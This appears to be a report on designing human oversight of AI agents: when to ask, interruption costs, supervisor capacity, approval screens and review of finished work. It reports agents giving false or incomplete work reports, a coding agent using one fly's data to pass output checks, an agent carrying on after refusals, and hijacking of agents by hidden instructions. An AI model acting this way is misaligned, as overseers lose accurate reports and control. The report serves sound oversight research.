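Some questions have to wait. The agent can ask at the start whether old contracts count as duplicates, but it can't ask about the 60 unique files until it has compared the folders. It should then ask before it deletes anything. In the meantime, it can do work that doesn't depend on the answer.

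### Deciding while the work is under way

Waiting can also help an agent find out whether it needs help at all. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, August 2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which someone receives information bit by bit and must decide when to stop and act on it. After each step, the agent updates its estimate of its chance of success and either continues or hands the task over. In the paper, it hands over to a stronger AI model, not to a person.

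A simple version of the rule compares handing over now with finishing the task alone. The agent should hand over when its estimated chance of success is below

q − c/w + k/w

where q is the probability that the helper succeeds, and k is the cost of the computing the agent still has to do. If the helper is perfect and no work remains, this becomes 1 − c/w, the same threshold as in the basic rule.

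This version ignores the value of waiting for more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, it handed over 62% of tasks after the first step. The optimal rule accounts for what the agent might learn by continuing, and handed over only 40% of tasks in total. It also got 96.0% of answers right, compared with 93.4%, at a lower cost. But a single fixed threshold, chosen by trying several values, did almost as well, with 95.8% correct at the same cost.

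Poor estimates did more damage. Shaikh altered some of the tasks the agent would fail so that they gave the same signals as successes. When this affected 30% of the failures, the share of correct answers fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also handed over only 37% of tasks, down from 47%, although it needed just as much help as before. No threshold can fix this, because the agent's signals don't distinguish these failures from successes.

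Shaikh concludes that calibration, how closely the agent's estimated chances of success match its actual success rate, matters more than the decision rule. A mathematical bound supports this. When the threshold is at the break-even point, bad estimates increase the loss by at most w times their average error. The simulation also supports it, although the rule still mattered, since the simple version did clearly worse than a well-chosen fixed threshold.

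There is less evidence from real models. On 257 programming tasks, Shaikh tested a small coding model that could hand over to a larger one. The estimates of success barely distinguished successes from failures at the start but did so moderately well by the end, so waiting did provide information. The test used a fixed threshold, so it didn't show whether the optimal rule would have done better.

Waiting was also harmless in these tests, because the model was only writing an answer. An agent working on a shared drive can safely gather evidence by reading files, but not by deleting them. Unlike a larger model, a human helper may also become less reliable with each request.

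### When help comes too late

A field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, shows what can happen when a person takes over from an AI agent partway through. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer-service workers on the company's Taobao marketplace in August 2024. The company randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that handled some standard customer chats. These workers also had their own customers to help.

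Chats suitable for the agent became about 17% shorter in the supervised group, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who contacted the company again about the same problem didn't clearly change. The supervisors' own chats got slightly better ratings, apparently because the agent left them more time for those customers.

The researchers then compared the agent's chats with similar ones that workers in the other group had handled from start to finish.

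| How the person became involved | Chats | Change in repeat contacts | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem the agent couldn't solve | 4,879 | None detected | None detected |
| Software detected an upset customer | 954 | +6.0 percentage points | −0.93 |
| The worker chose to step in | 1,362 | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 3,874 | None detected | −0.86 |

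When the agent reached the limits of its ability, workers could take over with no measurable loss of quality, although the chats took longer. They did much worse when they took over after the customer had become upset. These handoffs usually came later in the chat, and workers then sent fewer messages and did less to diagnose the problem or offer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought the conversation was beyond saving. Pay may also have contributed, since workers could earn a quality bonus on their ordinary chats but were paid by volume for the kind the agent handled.

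The company randomly assigned workers to the two groups, but it didn't control which customers became upset. The researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics of the customer, worker and conversation, but the customers in the matched chats weren't necessarily upset. Some upset customers would have given a low rating no matter who helped them. Ratings also fell by 0.86 points when nobody stepped in, so customers may simply have disliked talking to the agent. The rise in repeat contacts is better evidence that late help solved fewer problems.

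Workers who stepped in on their own usually did so earlier and had better results than those who took over after the software detected an upset customer. They may also have picked the chats that were easiest to save. Still, a trigger that depends on visible frustration will often bring a person in after much of the damage is done. Without a better trigger, workers could step in sooner only if they noticed the problem themselves while handling an average of about three chats at once.

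## Reaching a supervisor who is busy with something else

The Taobao workers looked after about three chats at once. Someone supervising ten agents has to divide their attention much further, and a simple calculation shows when it runs out.

If a careful decision takes about 33 seconds (the next section gives the source) and a supervisor can spare 15 minutes an hour, the supervisor can make about 27 decisions an hour. Ten agents that each ask six times an hour send 60 requests, which would take about 33 minutes.

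If the agents carry on with other work after asking, the backlog grows by about 33 requests an hour. After an eight-hour day, about 260 are waiting, and the supervisor would need more than nine extra hours at the same pace to clear them. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't exceed ten, but each agent works for ten minutes and then waits about 12 for a reply, so it is idle more than half the time.

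The supervisor could also clear the backlog of 60 requests in 15 minutes by spending 15 seconds on each, but the decisions would no longer be careful.

| Change | Requests per hour | Supervisor's time per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 33 minutes |
| Four agents instead of ten | 24 | 13 minutes |
| An automated reviewer settles 60% of requests | 24 | 13 minutes |
| Similar requests arrive in batches of six | 60, in 10 batches | 10 minutes |

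The last row assumes that the first request in a batch takes 33 seconds and each similar one adds five. If the six requests have nothing in common, the supervisor needs as long as before.

Even 24 requests an hour would produce a queue, because they don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and the supervisor's 15 minutes are spread across the hour, the average wait is u / (2m(1 − u)) hours, where m is the number of requests the supervisor can handle per hour and u is the share of that capacity in use. The average wait is about eight minutes with four agents (u = 88%) and about two minutes with three (u = 66%).

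### What an interruption costs

These figures leave out the time the supervisor needs to get back to their own work. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. After 41% of email alerts, employees switched to their email within 15 seconds. After an alert, they spent an average of nine and a half minutes in email and other programs before returning to any program they had left. When they had responded immediately, they took about 16 more minutes to resume what they had been doing. After 27% of all alerts, including those for instant messages, they took more than two hours to return to the window they had been using.

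A single approval request should keep a supervisor away from their work for less time than this. A few very long absences raise the averages, and some people probably left their old task because an email brought more important work. But after switching, people also opened emails at about seven times their usual rate, and a manager who picks up a phone to approve a command may drift in the same way. Employees returned sooner when the window they had left was still mostly visible, which is a reason not to let a request cover the whole screen.

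Even short interruptions reduce how many decisions a supervisor can make. If each interruption takes one extra minute, the supervisor can make nine decisions in 15 minutes instead of 27 when handling them one at a time. If the supervisor groups them into four sittings an hour, switching takes four minutes, which leaves 11 minutes for 20 decisions.

How disruptive an interruption is also depends on when it comes. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes a system that holds notifications until a breakpoint, when a person moves from one unit of activity to the next. A programmer reaches a fine breakpoint on stopping to run some code, and a coarse one on leaving programming for something unrelated. In the researchers' earlier experiments, interruptions at breakpoints were less disruptive than immediate ones, and coarser breakpoints were better. They had chosen those moments by hand. In *Effects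 of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007), they tried to automate the choice. Their software detected breakpoints reasonably well but was worse at telling the types apart, though waiting for a breakpoint still reduced frustration.

A system also has to decide how long to wait for a good moment. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) weighs the expected harm of delaying an alert against the harm of interrupting, based on the person's activity and the content of the message. Suppose interrupting a manager during a presentation does ten units of harm, interrupting during a pause does one, and each minute of delay does half a unit. Waiting for the pause avoids nine units of harm, so it is worthwhile if the pause comes in less than 18 minutes.

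Software usually can't predict when a busy supervisor will pause. One solution is *bounded deferral*, which holds an alert until the person is free or a set deadline arrives. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) recorded 4,803 busy periods among 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. They lasted 43 seconds on average, and the great majority ended within two minutes. The paper also calculated, from one week of two employees' email, that delaying alerts by up to four minutes would have reduced the number arriving at busy moments from 20 to four for one employee and from 80 to none for the other.

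Those were short bursts of activity at a desk. In an hour-long meeting, a four-minute limit would only move the interruption to another part of the meeting. An agent that can see the manager's calendar could wait until the meeting ends, if the request can wait that long.

A supervisor who gets no alerts from an agent has to keep checking whether it needs a decision. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) found in *Notifications and Awareness* that people preferred to keep email alerts, despite the interruptions, because they would otherwise have to keep checking for new messages.

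### Immediate, negotiated, mediated and scheduled delivery

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) tested four ways to deliver interruptions. Thirty-six people played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. In each four-and-a-half-minute trial, the computer also gave them 80 small color- or shape-matching puzzles. The game kept running while a puzzle covered it.

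| Method | When the puzzle appeared | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At once | Quickest answers, few puzzles left undone | Most mistakes on the puzzles |
| Negotiated | When the player chose, after a brief flash | Most jumpers saved | Slower answers, more puzzles left undone |
| Mediated | When software judged that the game was quiet | Few puzzles left undone | Hard to predict |
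| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Fewest switches, easy to predict | Fewest jumpers saved, more puzzles left undone |

McFarlane recommends negotiated delivery unless small delays are critical, in which case immediate delivery is better. Negotiated delivery was the favorite of 17 participants but the least favorite of five.

Scheduled delivery may suit office work better than it suited the game, because a spreadsheet stays as the manager left it, while the jumpers kept falling. The weakness of negotiated delivery is more worrying with agents, because a supervisor who can always put off a request may never answer it.

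Recent work on AI agents also favors unobtrusive requests. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents, who wanted any help during a wait to stay in the background. An early design, in which suggestions popped up and vanished, grabbed people's attention, so the researchers replaced it with a side panel that lists choices the agent has made that the user never specified. Sixteen people then worked with and without the panel. They left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits without it and 7 of 63 with it. They also reported a higher mental workload with the panel, and the study measured attention and progress, not how many errors people caught.

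A side panel can't reach someone who has left the desk, and many people want to leave. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people ran three agent tasks at once, and eight said they would like to do something else and come back to review the work. But supervisors can't easily tell when to come back. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, six of eight people said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take control at any time. Pu and colleagues tried to predict the length of each wait with a language model, but gave up because the predictions weren't accurate enough. The agent therefore has to contact the supervisor when it needs an answer.

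### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have long studied how many machines one operator can handle, a number they call *fan-out*. The estimate uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably while the operator ignores it, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it working well again:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

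If each agent works for ten minutes and then needs a 33-second decision, a supervisor who does nothing else can handle 600/33 + 1, or about 19 agents. One who can spare a quarter of their time could handle four or five.

Even for a full-time supervisor, an estimate of 19 agents is optimistic, because the formula ignores the time agents spend waiting for the supervisor. If 19 agents start similar jobs at 9:00, they will all ask for the supervisor at about 9:10, and the last will wait almost ten minutes. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) corrects for this by adding waiting time to interaction time. With an average wait of two minutes, the estimate falls to about five.

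In a simulation where each operator supervised four military drones, including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could handle by up to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because operators had lost track of the situation and didn't notice that a drone needed them. The predicted number still fell by 36% in a highly automated version that needed the operator only for exceptions.

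The correction may be too severe for office agents, because an agent waiting to delete a folder usually loses only time, while a drone that waits can miss its target. Other problems with the formula do apply to office agents. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they stopped making progress. The results were consistently too high, because real users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end and gave it shorter tasks if they didn't trust it. Interaction time should also rise with the number of robots, because the operator has to work out which one needs help and recall what it was doing.

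Leaving some of a supervisor's capacity unused makes sense. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010) also found signs in simulations that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. A part-time supervisor's own work counts towards that 70%, so a manager in a meeting may have passed the limit before any agent asks a question.

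### Rules for delivering requests

A request's urgency should depend on what happens while it waits, not on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A request to delete the only copies of 60 contracts is serious, but it can wait until the manager's meetings are over because the files are safe in the meantime. A request about a public link to the contracts is urgent because more people may open the link while the agent waits.

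The table shows one possible set of rules for the shared drive. The times are only examples.

| Effect of a delay | Example | Delivery | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm grows | A link has made contracts public | Alert the manager at once, and a deputy after five minutes | Switch off the link, if the manager allowed this in advance |
| Much of the work stops | Do old contracts count as duplicates? | At the next break, or within 30 minutes | Leave the contracts alone and sort other folders |
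| Little is lost | Delete 1,340 spare copies | In a batch after the meetings | Keep the copies and mention them in the summary |

Fixed rules should set the urgency level where possible. If agents can choose it freely, they may mark too many requests as urgent, and the supervisor will learn to ignore the label.

Batching works when one judgement covers every item. Software can group requests using facts it can check, such as whether two files are identical. On the shared drive, the 1,340 copies could go in one batch, while the 60 unique files need a separate request at the top of the screen. A single request to delete 1,400 files would hide the unique ones, even if it listed every name. The manager should be able to approve part of a batch, and the approval should not extend to anything outside that batch. Splitting requests can also hide a problem. Fifty small payments to one supplier may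 each look ordinary, so the manager needs to see the total as well.

Requests should expire when the answer no longer matters, so that the manager doesn't return to a list of outdated questions. Approvals can also go out of date. If the manager has approved deleting a folder, the software can check its contents just before deleting it, and the agent can ask again if anything has changed. A time limit on approvals is cruder, but it covers changes that software can't detect, such as a phone call from the legal department.

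While it waits for an answer, the agent should do only reversible work that doesn't depend on that answer. It shouldn't try to get the same result another way, such as by emptying the folder one file at a time, or build an index that assumes the files are gone. It should also limit its reminders, since each one interrupts the supervisor again.

### When nobody answers

A manager who doesn't reply may have missed the request, or may have wanted to check something first. Suppose they would approve 90 out of 100 requests and refuse the other 10. Approving takes one tap, so they answer 80% of the requests they would approve. Refusing takes more thought, so they answer only 40% of the requests they would refuse. That leaves 24 unanswered requests, including 6 they would have refused.

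So a quarter of the unanswered requests are bad, compared with a tenth of all requests, which makes silence evidence against consent in this case. If the manager missed requests at random, a tenth of the unanswered ones would be bad, and silence would not be evidence either way.

Those odds are far too poor for an irreversible action. If losing the contracts would be 1,000 times as bad as an interruption, going ahead after silence has an expected loss equal to 250 interruptions. Keeping the folder for another day does very little harm. Treating silence as approval would also mean that a broken notification had the same effect as a yes. An attacker who controlled the agent's timing could get any action approved by making the agent ask while the supervisor was asleep.

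An agent can go ahead with reversible work without a further reply if the manager has agreed to this beforehand. A manager who says "Rename the folders at four o'clock unless I object" has given permission in advance and can still withdraw it before then.

A cautious default can hold up useful work. In the example, the manager would have approved 18 of the 24 unanswered requests. If each of those 18 blocks lasts two hours, they add up to 36 hours of delay, although the agents may have other things to do in that time. Cummings and Mitchell note a similar problem with vehicles that follow a preset plan when the operator doesn't respond, since the mission is likely to suffer if waits grow unexpectedly. Users who keep returning to unfinished work may also switch to a mode in which the agents never ask.

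Sometimes doing nothing is irreversible. If a supplier's contract renews automatically at midnight, doing nothing may commit the company for another year. The agent should ask days before such a deadline, while there is still time to reach a deputy. The manager can also choose a fallback when setting the task, such as asking the supplier for a short extension.

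## What an approval request should show

Even a supervisor who reads a request in full can't tell that it is bad if it omits the relevant facts. In the earlier auditor example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the request to send "report.csv" doesn't show that the file contains raw invoices or that the user had allowed only summary totals.

To see the problem, the supervisor has to connect the original instruction, the step where the agent built the file, and the pending email. The paper calls this a *cumulative* violation. A payment to a forbidden recipient would be a *local* violation, because the problem is visible in the request itself. A prompt that highlights the recipient would help the supervisor catch the forbidden payment but not the raw invoices.

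A full log of the agent's work contains the evidence, but the supervisor has to find the relevant lines and work out how they fit together.

### An experiment with four approval screens

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, six of which broke the user's stated rules, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests came from tasks of up to 12 steps involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

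- The *conventional prompt* gave a short description of the action.
- The *exact-action prompt* added the details of the command, such as the file and the recipient.
- The *chronological log* added the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in order.
- The *consequence screen* held the same facts as the log but organised them around the combined effect of the action.

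| | Conventional prompt | Exact-action prompt | Chronological log | Consequence screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension answers correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

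Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the chronological log than with the conventional prompt. Reorganising the same facts into the consequence screen lowered them by another 8.3 points. After adjustment for task type, task length and request order, this second reduction was 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so better organisation may have made no difference to unsafe approvals. The evidence that it saved time is slightly better. People decided about five seconds faster than with the log, and the interval just excluded zero.

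People given more information became better at telling bad requests from harmless ones, not just stricter. With the conventional prompt, people refused 45% of the bad requests and 8% of the harmless ones, a gap of 37 points. With the consequence screen, they refused 76% and 14%, a gap of 62 points.

If the same rates held for 1,000 requests of which 30 were bad, the consequence screen would stop about nine more bad requests than the conventional prompt. But it would also lead people to refuse about 57 more harmless ones, and the decisions would take nearly five hours longer in total. A screen like this therefore suits the few consequential requests that remain after a sandbox or an automated reviewer has dealt with routine ones. The earlier estimate of a supervisor's workload used this screen's median time of 33 seconds.

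The unsafe approval rate at work could be much higher than 24%, because half the requests in the experiment were bad, and people miss a larger share of bad cases when they are rare. The researchers also didn't preregister their analyses and describe the results as exploratory.

The consequence screen didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. In these cases, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the consequence screen. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a diagram of how each file led to the next might work better.

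### Four principles

The consequence screen follows four principles:

1. *Restate the user's instruction.* The screen quotes the original restriction exactly, so that people don't have to rely on memory or on the agent's paraphrase.
2. *Show the exact action.* It names the tool, file and recipient that the software will actually use. If any of these change after approval, the software checks the action again.
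3. *State the combined consequence.* A statement just above the buttons explains that the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass that data to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the person still has to compare it with the instruction.
4. *Link each claim to evidence.* The person can open the logged steps behind the statement, and the screen marks any gaps in the evidence as gaps.

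The first principle matters for software as well as people. In a test, a monitor the researchers built detected 86% of cumulative violations. When they stopped it from comparing actions with the user's instructions, it detected only 38%, and false alarms on harmless actions rose from 4% to 13%. A general warning that an action is sensitive is therefore a poor substitute for the user's own rule.

But a screen can only repeat what the user has said. Every request in the experiment came with an explicit rule. The office manager, however, never mentioned the legal department, though good evidence may still remind them of it.

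### Where the facts should come from

The facts on the consequence screen come from a recorder that logs the agent's commands and their effects, and never from the agent's own account. The recorder also tracks where each file came from, so a file built from five others inherits the history of all five. This can make a harmless extract look sensitive, but it means the software can still trace the raw invoices after the agent renames them.

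Agents often describe their own work inaccurately. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Agents also leave a lot out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that agents' final messages in 5,851 coding sessions mentioned about one action in eleven. Any short message has to omit most steps, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but it could easily omit the step in which the agent copied the raw invoices.

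Both studies examined reports of finished work, and an agent may describe a single pending action more accurately. But an agent can't warn anyone about a problem it hasn't noticed. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. If hidden instructions have taken over the agent, its explanation may also serve the attacker.

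Recorders and monitors make mistakes too. In a test on 120 unsafe actions, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and marked the other six as lacking enough evidence to judge. When part of the record was missing, it detected only 64% of cumulative violations. In the experiment with volunteers, though, the researchers assumed that the consequence statements were correct. A supervisor who trusts a confident but wrong statement might do worse than one with no statement, and the researchers recommend testing this next.

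A log of past actions can't show what a new command will do. One solution is to run the command but hold back its changes until the user accepts them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that does this, so the user can review a list of changed and deleted files instead of guessing from the command. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user, who could reject them. This works for changes to files, but a file system can't take back a sent email or make an agent forget a password it has read.

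### Rewriting a deletion prompt

Suppose the agent on the shared drive wants to delete "contracts_old", and the manager's phone shows this:

`rm -rf "/Shared/contracts_old"`

The only answers are Allow and Deny, and nothing shows that 60 of the files have no copy. The table shows a better request.

| Field | What the manager sees | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision needed | Permanently delete the folder "contracts_old"? | Software, from the command |
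| Your instruction | "Remove duplicates and sort the contracts by client." | The manager's own message |
| Consequence | You would lose 60 contracts that exist nowhere else. The other 1,340 files have identical copies. (Links open both lists.) | Software, by comparing the files |
| Can you undo it? | No. This drive has no backup. | Software, from the drive's settings |
| What the agent is unsure of | Whether you want to keep old contracts that have no copy. | Agent |
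| Alternatives | Delete only the 1,340 copies, or move the whole folder to an archive for 30 days. | Agent, with effects checked by software |
| If you refuse | The folder stays as it is. The agent will sort the other folders and won't remove these files another way. | Software, which also blocks changes to the folder |

The consequence mentions the 60 unique files first because they are the reason to hesitate. "Delete 1,400 files, mostly duplicates" would be just as accurate, but a manager in a meeting might stop reading at "duplicates" and miss the unique files.

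*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether and how the user can reverse an action, with stronger warnings when recovery is difficult. In its survey, 69% of practitioners said they were less likely to allow deletions than other actions. But a deleted file can be restored if it has a backup, and the command looks the same whether or not a backup exists.

Only the agent can fill in the uncertainty field, and it should use the field to state the question it can't answer, such as "Do you want to keep old contracts that have no copy?" The manager can probably answer that in a few seconds, whereas "90% confident" gives them nothing to act on.

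Smaller requests need fewer fields. For the Codex script that replaced one word in a file, the prompt could show only the old line, the new line and the file's location, because seven fields would take too long to read for such a small edit.

Some people approve unnecessary actions even when the request describes them in plain language. In Yan's experiment, every prompt described the action in ordinary words, including the data, recipient or amount, and hid technical names behind an icon. Of the people who had to approve each action, 35% still let the assistant read their bank transactions, which the task didn't require. Some may have considered the request and not minded, but others may have needed a reminder that they had never asked for that access, which is a reason to show the original instruction next to the action.

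### How much explanation helps

An agent can also explain why it wants to act, but this may not help people catch its mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested the effect of explanations with 1,626 people. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. All the groups they compared had advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as a human. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation.

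Explanations can work better when they make a wrong answer easy to spot. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with suggestions from a simulated AI. The explanation was a highlighted route to the suggested exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

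People who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong exits on the largest mazes, but the route made no clear difference on small and medium ones. Solving a very large maze alone is slow, while following a coloured line until it hits a wall is much quicker. A written list of turns, which people had to trace through the maze themselves, didn't help.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when correct ones paid more. Overreliance is then partly a choice that a designer can influence.

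Suppose 3% of requests to delete files from the shared drive are bad, and a check always reveals the problem. If the manager has to spend 20 minutes searching the drive for copies, checking is worthwhile only if a bad deletion would cause more than 11 hours of extra work. If the request links to a list of the files that have no other copy, and the manager can read it in 20 seconds, the threshold falls to 11 minutes.

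An agent should therefore give reasons the manager can check. "The folder appears to be obsolete" sounds reasonable but is hard to verify. If the agent instead writes "These 1,340 files have identical copies" and links to the list, the manager can easily verify the claim and would also see that the agent had overlooked the other 60 files.

Newer experiments give little reason to expect prose explanations written by language models to help more on their own. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a model's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong,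 and didn't change their accuracy.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found no significant change in accuracy or overreliance when people received a language model's analysis along with a prediction. These experiments used predictions and test questions, so they don't show exactly how much an agent's explanation would mislead someone who knows their files well.

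Some research supports showing sources instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a question-answering study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources. Even good evidence has to be brief. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 42% of practitioners said they sometimes skim or skip an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. A short statement with links lets supervisors read further only when something looks wrong.

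### Whether the agent should recommend an answer

An agent that asks "Delete this folder?" is already recommending deletion. It could instead ask what to do with the folder and give the evidence for and against each option. Researchers call this *evaluative AI*. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts it with systems that "recommend and defend" a single answer, and notes that it takes people more effort and that they may prefer a simple recommendation. The extra effort is a serious drawback for a busy supervisor.

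The evidence that showing the case for each possible answer improves decisions is modest. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, an AI highlighted either the words that supported its own answer or the words that supported each possible answer. Wrong advice misled people less when they saw support for each answer. But in the main experiment, the two kinds of explanation produced no significant difference in overall accuracy.

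A recommendation also contains useful information. An agent that has compared 1,400 files may identify the redundant ones more accurately than the manager can, and if it is usually right, following its advice saves time. But the manager may also follow the advice when it is wrong.

It makes sense for the agent to recommend an answer when the manager can undo the action, since a mistake would do little harm. For an irreversible action, the request can show each option's consequences without preselecting any of them. This is a design judgement, because these experiments didn't test recommendations in agents' requests. A designer could also hide the agent's recommendation until the manager has answered, which is one of several ways to make people stop and think.

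### Answers other than yes and no

When an approval request offers only Allow and Deny, a supervisor who refuses can't say whether the agent may try another way. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

In the paper's example, a user may want to stop the agent from reading a password file, or to rule out any approach that needs the password. The rewritten request could separate these two kinds of refusal by offering "Delete only the copies", "Archive the folder", "Keep everything" and a box for other instructions. A manager who chose "Keep everything" would be refusing every way of removing the files, not just one command.

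More options take longer to read, and an agent that writes the list can leave out the best option. The software should therefore always add an option to change nothing, along with the box for other instructions. Yan's experiment and the one with four approval screens offered only approval or refusal, so neither shows whether extra options reduce mistakes.

An option such as "don't ask again" should be kept separate because it also decides future requests. The Codex prompt for the one-word edit listed it among the answers to that edit. It would be safer to ask about future permission only after the person has answered the current request, and to state which later actions that permission would cover.

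## Summaries and the review of finished work

When the office manager gets back from two meetings, the agent may have finished the job. The manager then has to judge an hour of work they didn't watch. They can read the trace, which is the record of the agent's steps, or a summary.

The full trace of an agent's work is usually too long for a busy supervisor to read. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a system of five agents that had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

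A summary takes a minute to read, but it leaves out most of the steps, possibly including the one that went wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 participants, to find a better way to show people what an agent had done. They used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser. Its trace describes every action, with short summaries in between and screenshots alongside.

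In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. They ended up with the wrong result in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect tuna recipes, and ten of 12 to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with day tickets. Most of the mistakes were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

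Reading the trace doesn't always help, because the trace can be wrong. In the failed pizza order, the trace recorded three items added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

The agent had also made choices nobody had asked it to make. It assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed. Some participants changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw the result. One got five of the six tuna recipes and decided that was probably good enough. An agent can't decide alone whether a partial result is good enough, so its summary has to show the person where the result falls short.

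### Sensible steps and wrong answers

In the second study, people looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was right. The researchers tried three shorter displays, all with links to screenshots:

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The *citation* display explained the answer in a short text, with the evidence linked to each claim.
- The *specification* listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions behind the answer.

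| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Judged correctly when the answer was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from task difficulty. But people's comments on their mistakes help explain why the flowchart did worst. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

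A sensible process is weak evidence of a right answer, because an agent can follow a good plan and still slip on one step, such as reading a price from the wrong row. Suppose 30% of an agent's answers are wrong, and its process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. A supervisor who sees a sensible process should lower their estimate of the chance of error only from 30% to about 28%. A flowchart makes this worse because it shows the plan clearly but leaves out the details that would reveal the slip.

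Supervisors need to check the process as well as the answer. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had data on how fast a group of fruit flies moved while a light was on and while it was off. It was supposed to calculate the averages for each fly and then average those across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data to represent all of them.

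That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final figures were within the permitted margin, and the agent would have passed if the team had checked only its output. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the figures. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut would have given a wrong answer for a less typical fly.

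A flowchart with a box labeled "average the speeds" would also have looked fine. To catch this error, a reviewer had to know that averaging each fly separately was the step that mattered, and check how the agent had done it.

### A faster review that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

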